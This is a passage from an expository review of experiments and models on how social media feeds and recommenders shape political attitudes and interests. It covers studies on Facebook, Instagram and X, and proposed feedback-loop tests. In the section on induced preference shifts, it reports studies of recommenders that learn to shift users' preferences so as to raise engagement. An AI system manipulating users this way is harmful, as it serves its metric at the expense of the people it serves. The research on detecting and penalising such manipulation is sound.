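An imitation platform that people use only once also misses the changes that carry over from one visit to the next. Liu's site based its recommendations on the current video, not on months of viewing history, and users could not follow an account and see its posts the next day. By contrast, an experiment on X's live feed found shifts in some political attitudes and lasting changes in whom users followed, according to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain.

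Researchers can now have much of the control that an imitation platform offers without asking people to use an unfamiliar site. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers can replace the recommender or the interface on Bluesky, a social network built on shared protocols, while participants still read live posts.

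## Field experiments on live feeds

In a field experiment on a live feed, researchers change what randomly chosen users of a platform see, then survey them and a control group. Unlike in a single session on an imitation platform, participants keep their own friends and habits, and the change lasts for weeks or months. The results so far seem to conflict. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 changed people's feeds considerably without detectably changing their political attitudes, whereas an experiment on X in 2023 shifted some political opinions.

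### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The earlier experiments were part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which Meta's researchers ran with outside academics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy, or feasibility reasons, and it could not censor the findings.

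In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess and co-authors (2023) gave some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their answers showed no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

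In a second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess and co-authors (2023) removed reshares (posts passed on by someone other than their author) from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, but they knew less about the news. Princeton SPIA attributes the drop in knowledge to the fact that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

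The drop in news knowledge shows that three months of a different feed can affect what people know, and that the surveys could detect this. A design too weak to detect anything is therefore a less likely explanation for the lack of measured effects on attitudes.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The experiment that bears most directly on echo chambers reduced how much people saw from their own political side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 US adults over the same three months. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and the researchers estimated the politics of Pages and groups from their audiences. For half of the participants, they then ranked all content from friends, Pages and groups on the participant's own side as low as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

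| Source of posts seen | Control group | Reduced group |
|---|---|---|
| Same political side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Posts from sources that leaned neither way filled most of the freed space. The group shown fewer like-minded posts also saw slightly less uncivil content and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. Their time spent on Facebook did not change detectably. They partly compensated through selective exposure, engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they saw and at a lower rate with posts from the other side.

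Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization, extremity of political views and belief in false claims. The estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 standard deviations (SD) for seven of the measures, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also made 272 comparisons between subgroups, such as conservatives and liberals or heavy and light consumers of political content, and found no statistically significant effects.

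The change affected a large share of the feed but may have removed little political content. The average participant in the reduced group saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Only 6.9% of what the median US user saw on Facebook was explicitly political. If that share held for the 51-post difference, three or four of those posts a day would have been political. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all like-minded content because a friend's posts about other subjects can still signal a political identity, but such signals may persuade people less than arguments do.

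Another experiment from the same project, also run around the 2020 election, tested a smaller change to the feed. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure by about 70% to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They again found no measurable effects on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it. In the critique *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney researcher points out that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

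### Emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

While the experiments were running, Meta changed the control groups' ranked feed by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and co-authors had not reported these measures in the paper on chronological feeds. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November.

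The objection mainly concerns what the ranked feed showed. Guess and co-authors reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Because the emergency measures were in place, that figure may overstate how much Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, its share without them would have been only about 22% smaller than the chronological feed's.

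This correction is rough. The measures began when the experiment was over 40% complete, which makes 24% too large an adjustment. But false claims may have surged after the election, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24%. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. The ordinary ranking may well have reduced untrustworthy content, but probably by less than the published figure.

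Guess and co-authors acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider that insufficient because the ranking used for comparison changed partway through the experiment. The dispute has since expanded to include Meta's role. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings harder to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, who worked on the project, state that the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, that Meta paid them nothing, and that it could not block publication. These safeguards protect the analysis from interference, but they do not prevent the feed from changing during the experiment.

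The emergency measures limit how far the null results on attitudes generalize. The comparison with a chronological feed used an unusually clean version of Facebook's ranking, so we can't tell from it how the ordinary version would have compared. In the experiments that removed reshares or like-minded posts, both groups had ranked feeds, and the measures presumably affected both. Those comparisons are therefore fair, but their results still come from an unusual period.

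The platforms have also changed since. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the chronological-feed experiment took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021. Recommended posts from strangers now make up much more of Facebook's feed than they did then.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had been using a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked tab, "For you", which included posts from strangers, and a chronological tab, "Following". This allowed the researchers to run the experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one tab.

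The participants were US adults on the polling company YouGov's panel who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. This in effect created two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some chronological-feed users and one that switched it off for some ranked-feed users. Participants spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed between July and September, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

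| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican issues among policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
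| Conservative accounts followed | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Participants gave 4.7 percentage points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The figure for conservative accounts rose by 3.7 points. All these differences were statistically significant.

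Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which reduces the risk that a chance result on a single question misleads. Switching the algorithm on moved this index by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. The change is modest, but substantial for seven weeks of a different feed.

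In the X experiment, switching on the algorithmic feed did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. These results match those of the Meta experiments.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political outcomes. A small sample doesn't explain this, since 3,759 people had begun on the ranked feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological one. The estimated effect on the overall index was 0.02 SD, still in the conservative direction, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.04. This result is clearly inconsistent with the 0.12 SD shift in the liberal direction that would be expected if switching the algorithm off simply undid the effect of switching it on.

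### Accounts that users keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranking shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of those accounts. Posts from these accounts then appear in the chronological feed too, so users keep seeing them after they leave the ranked tab and its recommendations stop.

To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked volunteers to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, ranked and chronological. Posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts were about 20% more common there than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

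People who switched the algorithm on followed more of the accounts it favoured, especially those of conservative activists, but not significantly more liberal accounts or news outlets. The change also appeared in their chronological feeds, which the extension could record even for people assigned to the ranked tab. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

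This is the closest evidence so far that content ranking and network ties can act together in a loop. The ranking changed what people saw, which changed whom they followed, which in turn changed what a feed without ranking would show them. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the effects of friend suggestions also outlasted the suggestions.

A model of the social network X in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) illustrates why switching off ranking can have so little effect. In the model, users with a chronological feed see only accounts they have already engaged with. Removing the ranking lowers their engagement and spreads it more evenly over those accounts, but doesn't change the set of accounts.

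The explanation could also account for why leaving a platform has different effects from changing its feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in an earlier experiment, in 2018. Deactivation removes followed accounts along with the ranking, but it also removes everything else on Facebook and frees up time, so the result is weak evidence for the role of followed accounts in particular.

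### How well the explanation holds up

The people switched to the algorithmic feed and those switched away from it had chosen different feeds before the study. Random assignment makes the comparison within each group fair, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. Chronological users were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news, and they had changed the default setting. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on measured characteristics. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could have affected both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a change.

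Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers infer persistence from the accounts people followed. People who switched the algorithm on followed different accounts, and those accounts would have filled more of their chronological feeds. Their feeds would therefore probably have stayed different if they had switched back, but it is unknown whether their opinions would have too.

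The table allows a partial check of the persistence explanation. If long-time users of the ranked feed had already been through the same change, people who had just turned it on should have come to resemble them. The two groups were close on all three political questions: 42.5% against 43.3% on policy priorities, 25.2% against 23.4% on the Trump investigations, and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky. This fits the explanation, but the groups may have differed before either had used the ranked feed.

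The same figures are evidence against a runaway loop. People who had used the ranked feed for years were not much further to the right than people who had just switched to it, as they would be if opinions had kept moving at the pace of those seven weeks. The effect may level off quickly, or X's ranking may have begun to push opinions to the right only recently. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, but that study measured what the ranking showed, not how users' opinions changed.

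There is less evidence on followed accounts than on opinions. Only 2,387 participants had usable data on the accounts they followed, and 556 of them had begun on the chronological feed. The researchers collected the lists once, after the final survey, so they could not track changes in anyone's list. The recordings of feeds at the end of the study came from 599 people. If a quarter of them had begun on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the estimate of how that feed changed is based on about 150 people.

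It's also unclear what the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% measures. The paper describes it as the chance of following any conservative account. In two groups of about 280 people, that would mean roughly 22 people in one and 33 in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But the reported margin of error is much narrower than those counts would produce. The figures fit better as the average share of conservative accounts among all those a person followed, and the paper labels the outcome "conservative share" elsewhere. If so, the difference is statistically sound, but it describes the mix of accounts people followed, not how many people followed a conservative one.

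The experiment also does not show that following new accounts changed anyone's opinions. The algorithm could have changed people's opinions first, and they could then have followed accounts that suited their new views. Both changes could also have come directly from the posts in the ranked feed. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary which accounts people follow as well as which feed they use.

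Some participants did not stay on their assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they had complied always or most of the time, and the browser extension recorded 89% compliance among those who ran it. Because the researchers compared people by assigned feed, lapses would tend to make the effects look smaller. Lapses could explain the asymmetry only if people told to leave the ranked feed lapsed far more often than the others. Correcting for self-reported compliance hardly changed the results.

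### A rightward shift and a user's own interests

The experiment found that X's algorithm changed opinions, but this doesn't show that it amplified users' existing interests. Preference amplification would push people on the left further left and people on the right further right, whereas X's ranking showed more conservative content to both. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological feed. Among Republicans and Independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%.

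The ranking did respond to users' politics in one way, by promoting activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. Opinions also seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Republicans already leaned right, so their shift to the right may mean that the feed amplified their existing views somewhat. But the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and nothing similar happened on the left.

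The general push to the right has two possible explanations. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of a feed depend on its owner's preferences. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranking promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in that period was more conservative content. If so, a platform with different users, or X in another country, might push opinions the other way. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it recorded what the ranking promoted without establishing why.

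### What removing an algorithm cannot reveal

The X experiment suggests caution about the null results from Facebook and Instagram. When researchers switch people who have used a ranked feed for years to a chronological one, ranking has already influenced the chronological feed. The difference between the two feeds can therefore be small even if ranking's total influence has been large.

Suppose Ruth joined a platform and followed 40 accounts, one of them about running. Over the years, the ranked feed led her to follow ten more running accounts. If every account posts equally often, running now makes up 22% of her chronological feed (11 of every 50 posts). Suppose it makes up 30% of her ranked feed. An experiment that switched off the ranking would measure a difference of 8 percentage points. But if she had never had the ranked feed, she would follow only her original 40 accounts, and running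 would make up 2.5% of her posts. The algorithm's full effect is therefore 27.5 points, and the experiment would miss more than two-thirds of it.

The same reasoning applies to opinions. People don't usually abandon an opinion just because they stop hearing the argument that persuaded them. If a feed changed someone's mind years ago, three months without that feed might not reverse the change, even if the person no longer follows the accounts responsible.

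Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged before the X results appeared that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use, and that reducing like-minded content might lower polarization less than increasing it would raise it. They found no sign that the effects differed by how long ago a person had joined Facebook. This is only weak evidence against the idea that long use had hidden an effect, because even someone who had joined a year earlier would have had time to collect friends and Pages through Facebook's suggestions.

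Persistence may not explain Meta's null results, however. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 differed in their users, their content and how many strangers' posts they recommended. The Meta experiments took place during a presidential election, when many people had already made up their minds. The surveys also asked about different things. The results don't conflict on affective polarization, because switching X's algorithm on did not change it either, although experiments with specially designed ranking rules have changed it. Persistence is needed only to explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on opinions about issues, and nobody has tested whether switching Facebook's ranking on would have changed those opinions.

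The Meta experiments are therefore good evidence that removing ranking, reshares or like-minded posts from established users' feeds does little to their political attitudes within three months. They are much weaker evidence that ranking never affected those attitudes. A stronger test would start with people who have not used a ranked feed, switch one on for a random half, and later switch it off for some of that half. Part of this test would be ethically difficult. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content partly because increasing it might have harmed participants. Gauthier and colleagues had less of a problem because they switched people to the feed that X already gave its users by default.

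## Detecting a feedback loop

To detect a feedback loop, researchers need to measure the same people's engagement, feeds and interests more than once. They also need evidence that engagement changes what the feed shows, that the feed changes people's interests, and that those interests change what they engage with next. The experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off provided part of this evidence, but it couldn't show whether a change of opinion led anyone to engage with different posts.

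A narrowing feed is weak evidence that a feedback loop is changing the user, since TikTok's feed also narrowed for automated accounts that followed a fixed script.

Rising prediction accuracy is also weak evidence. Suppose a user finishes 80% of cooking videos and 50% of everything else. If cooking makes up half of the feed, the best possible predictions of which videos the user will finish are right 65% of the time. If cooking makes up nine-tenths of the feed, they are right 77% of the time, even though the user hasn't changed and the recommender has learned nothing. Accuracy also rises when a recommender learns more about a fixed taste, or when unpredictable users leave.

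### Three experiments on one scale

Stray and colleagues propose a design for testing whether a video platform pushes users towards violent extremism. Classifier software scores every video for extremity. Exposure is the average score of the recommended videos. Engagement is the chance that a user watches at least two minutes of a recommended video, given its score and position. A count of extreme videos watched would rise whenever the feed offered more of them, but this chance can stay the same. A survey measures users' sympathy for violent radicalisation independently of what they watch.

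Three experiments with real users then test the three links:

1. **Engagement to exposure.** A browser extension engages with extreme videos in the background, more than the user does, and researchers record how the recommendations change.
2. **Exposure to thought.** Researchers make the recommended videos more or less extreme than usual and survey users before and after.
3. **Thought to engagement.** Researchers track what the users from the exposure experiment engage with once their views have shifted.

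Stray and colleagues suggest running the experiments for perhaps six months, with enough people to detect effects that build up slowly or occur only in a minority. The closest research is on "reinforcing spirals", in which media habits and views strengthen each other. Most of it concerns television, newspapers or particular news sites, so it leaves out how people's engagement changes their feeds.

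### A worked case: dieting videos

Dieting videos are a useful non-political case because there is some evidence for each link in the feedback loop. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report on internal research, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled what Instagram showed them over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The survey measures an outcome independent of clicks, but Meta's researchers said they could not establish the causal direction. Teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies may have sought the material out.

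TikTok data raise the same difficulty. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. According to a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), the people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. The review suggests a loop driven by passive signals such as watch time. That is plausible, but the groups would differ in the same way if the recommender had correctly identified an existing preoccupation.

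Following people over time helps detect a feedback loop only if the analysis separates changes within a person from differences between people. The review describes a nine-week study of 252 female students, in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos, and both the disordered eating and the engagement increased. The analysis didn't separate the two kinds of variation, so the result might only mean that women who dieted more also watched more. A study of 229 Belgian girls did separate them and found no effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image, but its sample was far too small to detect changes within individuals. In short experiments, young women who watched such videos reported lower body satisfaction. It is still unclear whether months of use have a lasting effect.

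The three experiments could address this by studying adults who already see many dieting videos. A classifier would score how strongly each video promotes dieting, and participants would report in a monthly questionnaire how often they had skipped meals or cut out foods to lose weight.

In the engagement experiment, an extension that played dieting videos to the end in the background would lead the platform to recommend more of them to a real person. Researchers could avoid this by having the extension skip those videos, or by using a duplicate account that nobody watches. In the exposure experiment, they would remove dieting videos from a random half of the feeds and leave the rest unchanged. Stray and colleagues suggest a similar ethical limit for extremist videos, allowing researchers only to make a feed less extreme.

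The link from thought to engagement is the hardest to test. If people who are shown fewer dieting videos later skip the ones they do see, they may have lost interest, or just the habit of watching. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly offer some participants a course that improves body image without mentioning social media. If those participants then finished fewer dieting videos than the others, a change in habit caused by the feed couldn't be the reason.

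Using the same measures throughout allows researchers to combine the results. Suppose that:

- a 10-point rise in the chance of finishing dieting videos adds 4 points to their share of the feed;
- those 4 points add 0.2 to the questionnaire score;
- that 0.2 adds 1 point to the chance of finishing.

One trip around the loop then returns a tenth of the original rise. If the effects stay proportional, further trips add a hundredth, a thousandth and so on, and the 10-point rise ends at about 11.1, so the loop adds little even though all three links exist. If each trip returned half, the rise would reach 20 points. If each trip returned all of it or more, the growth would continue until something else stopped it. Three studies with unrelated measures could each find a significant effect without establishing what fraction each trip returns.

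### Removing the recommender's influence from ratings

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so some researchers try to extract the recommender's influence from existing data. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with a single table of users' ratings and no information about when anyone made them. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of two parts:

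observed ratings = true ratings + the recommender's contribution

Separating a total into its two parts requires strong assumptions, because many pairs of numbers add up to the same total. Sinha and colleagues assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has rated, and that users accept its influence with a constant probability, α. They also assume that the recommender leaves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings roughly unchanged, that its influence weakens with each round, and that its total effect stays limited.

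A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns of taste, such as a liking for both westerns and war films, and gives each pattern a strength. Under the assumptions, the recommender changes only the strengths:

observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

With α = 1, a weak pattern with a true strength of 0.1 appears as 0.101, while a strong one of 0.9 appears as 4.7. The method reverses this formula to estimate the true ratings. It then compares these estimates with the observed ratings item by item and flags the ratings that depart from a straight-line relationship.

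The method worked well on simulated ratings from a recommender much like the one it assumes. On real data, Sinha and colleagues calculated the share of ratings that showed signs of influence.

| Dataset | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | 4–5% |
| MusicLab (songs), download counts hidden | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, from smallest to largest version | 28%, 30%, 38% |

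The MusicLab comparison is the most convincing, because both versions had 48 songs and about 7,000 users, and the main difference was whether people could see what others had downloaded. Sinha and colleagues treat Jester as free of recommendations, so its low score also fits. But Jester has at most 140 jokes, whereas the largest MovieLens dataset has over 7,000 films, and dataset size may affect the score. Beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that features such as a wine's age influence many people's ratings in the same way. If so, a high score can reflect shared taste rather than a recommender's influence.

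The method also assumes that true ratings never change, so it can't detect interest drift. It could still help show that recommendations distorted a record of someone's tastes.

### Forecasting how a recommender would shift preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) allow preferences to change and try to forecast the change before a platform launches a new recommender. They train a neural network on logs of what each user was offered and chose, so that it can estimate the user's current preferences. The softmax formula, which turned scores into recommendations in the model of preference amplification, here turns those preferences into the probability that the user chooses each item on offer. β now measures how consistently people choose the items that match their preferences best. Training adjusts the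 network until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a program generates a list from it, simulates the user's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats the process many times.

The researchers have to supply the formula, and the scores they infer depend on it. If β is 2, Ruth's opening scores of 0.67 for the pasta recipe and 0.22 for the marathon diary mean she would pick the recipe 71% of the time when offered one of each. If β were 4, the same choices would imply a gap half as large. A poor formula tends to predict choices badly, which gives researchers some warning.

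Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with two standards, which they call "safe shifts": the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random. To penalise unwanted shifts, they train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items match the user's current preferences, initial preferences and random-feed preferences. A recommender that changes what a user likes and then serves the new taste gains on the first score but tends to lose on the other two.

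The test used simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain preferences, which created an incentive for a recommender to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows the scores for a recommender that considers only the next choice and for two that plan ahead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
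| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. These recommenders trained on the simulated users' true rules, which no platform would know. When the researchers used the learned network instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, making a manipulative system look much safer than it was.

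Real users may change in more complicated ways. The method also infers preferences from choices, so it would record someone who can't stop watching dieting videos as liking them. Checking the method on a real platform would require an independent questionnaire like the ones used in the three experiments.

### Warning signs a platform could compute

Simpler measures, such as the share of a user's weekly viewing that comes from a single category, can help a platform decide where to investigate. For an experiment at Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues flagged users if, on average over a week, more than 25% of the videos they saw were ones a classifier had judged to contain borderline nudity.

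Light users can trigger this kind of alarm by chance. If 10% of the videos in a feed are about dieting, someone who watches ten videos a week has a 7% chance of seeing three or more dieting videos, which is enough to exceed 25%. For someone who watches 100, the chance of exceeding 25% is negligible. Classifier errors and short-lived needs, such as planning a wedding, also cause false alarms.

A platform can also track the variety of what it shows. *PersonaAct* (2026), which sends simulated users to Chinese video platforms, measures variety with entropy, a number that is highest when videos are spread evenly over categories. Entropy can be expressed as the number of equally common categories that would give the same value. For example, if one of ten categories takes up half of the feed and the other nine share the rest equally, the feed is as varied as an even mix of six categories.

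Measures of variety can make low use look like narrowing interests. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares the share of available categories each user has interacted with to the median for all users. Over seven days, this measure of a filter bubble stayed stable for active users but worsened for those who watched fewer than three videos a day, probably because they had fewer chances to encounter new categories. Comparing variety over equal numbers of videos would help. Even then, recommendations may not be the cause of a decline. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, variety also fell when simulated users ignored recommendations.

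The speed at which scores move to extremes comes closer to measuring preference amplification. Kalimeris and colleagues track the length (magnitude) of the vector that represents a user, and how close the predicted chances of a like are to 0 or 1. Both can also grow for a new user with fixed tastes, as the system becomes more certain. The system's errors are more informative, because in their model the gap between predicted and actual likes persists only if tastes keep drifting. But engineers often pull estimates towards the average to avoid overreacting to sparse data, which can create a similar gap.

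For friend suggestions, a platform could monitor the share of new ties that connect members of the same group. Users' own preferences can make this share high without a feedback loop, as they would among the runners and cyclists even if the platform suggested strangers at random. Starting a new job or a university course can also produce a burst of ties with similar people.

### Ordinary change and the choice of baseline

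Users' interests often change without a recommender's influence. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares the categories of items that Amazon reviewers engaged with in successive periods and concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern. It classes the quarter of users whose interests changed most as having high drift, so an alarm based on that cut-off would flag one user in four even on a platform where interests hardly changed.

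A randomly chosen control group helps researchers separate the feed's effect from other causes. If interest in dieting rises every January, it should rise equally in both groups, and any remaining difference comes from the feed. But researchers still have to decide what feed the control group should get, and different choices can give different, equally correct measurements of the effect. Suppose interest in dieting starts at 3.0 on a ten-point scale. Six months later it averages 4.2 with the ranked feed, 3.9 with a chronological feed and 3.4 with random videos. The ranked feed has raised interest by 0.3 compared with the chronological feed and by 0.8 compared with random videos.

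Neither baseline is free of a recommender's influence, because past recommendations have affected both the accounts people follow and the videos creators make. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline would be a user who could see and consider everything available, but no such user exists, so they used random recommendations as a rough substitute.

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't show which changes are bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Whether it should never show him conspiracy theories or always show them depends on whether it is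 judged by his original preferences or his new ones.

The same numbers could apply to a change most people would welcome. Suppose the videos were about recovering from an eating disorder, and the user resisted them at first but later valued them. The mathematics would be identical, so it can't determine whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Judging a system by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, while judging it by their final preferences rewards any manipulation that ends in approval. Judging it by the preferences the person would have developed without the system gives up the chance to improve on those preferences. A stricter standard requires that the person prefer the system to its absence under every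 set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing meets this standard.

A platform that measured a 0.8-point rise in interest in dieting would therefore still have to decide whether the rise was harmful. It probably would be for someone with an eating disorder, but someone whose doctor had advised them to lose weight might have hoped for it when they started watching.

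## Changes to ranking and friend suggestion

A platform that decides its users are seeing too many dieting videos can show fewer of them, adjust its recommendations more slowly after each view, score posts differently, or suggest different people to follow. All of these change how users' engagement affects what the feed shows, which is the only part of the feedback loop the platform controls. Some also aim to change how the feed affects users, by repositioning the posts most likely to change how they feel. Researchers have tried several such changes on live feeds, but most of the others have been tested only in simulations.

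### Demoting one kind of video for some users

Kalimeris and colleagues tested the most direct measure on Facebook's video recommendations. They took about 37,000 users who had passed the weekly 25% threshold for borderline nudity (nudity mild enough to stay within Facebook's rules) and multiplied the score of every borderline video by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. A borderline video that scored 0.80 would drop to 0.08, below an ordinary video at 0.10, but would stay in the pool.

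Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The gap may have widened because users who were shown fewer borderline videos watched fewer, so the system lowered its estimate of their interest and showed them fewer still. That would be the feedback loop running in reverse, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

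Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers can give users a bad experience and that reducing them can help. The rise in interaction suggests that the ordinary ranking had been showing these users more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. But the researchers did not measure the users' interests, and users may still have wanted the videos as much as before but found fewer of them. The researchers could have tested this by lifting the demotion, offering both groups the same videos and comparing what each group chose.

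### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

A ranking system can also demote posts for their likely effect on readers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. A browser extension reordered each participant's "For you" feed on X before it appeared on screen, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

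The 1,256 participants each joined one of two experiments in the summer of 2024, both of which had their own control group. After three days with their normal feeds, the treated participants spent a week seeing either far fewer hostile posts or somewhat more. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's politics. The table shows differences from the control groups.

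| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift in warmth with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise: the margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the increase. The two shifts are also suspiciously similar in size. Hostile posts initially made up about 11% of the feed. The reduction lowered that share to about 1%, and the increase raised it to about 13%. If every hostile post had the same effect, the reduction should have moved feelings four times as far. The added posts may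 have had a stronger effect because they took the reader's side, or the samples may have been too small to reveal the difference.

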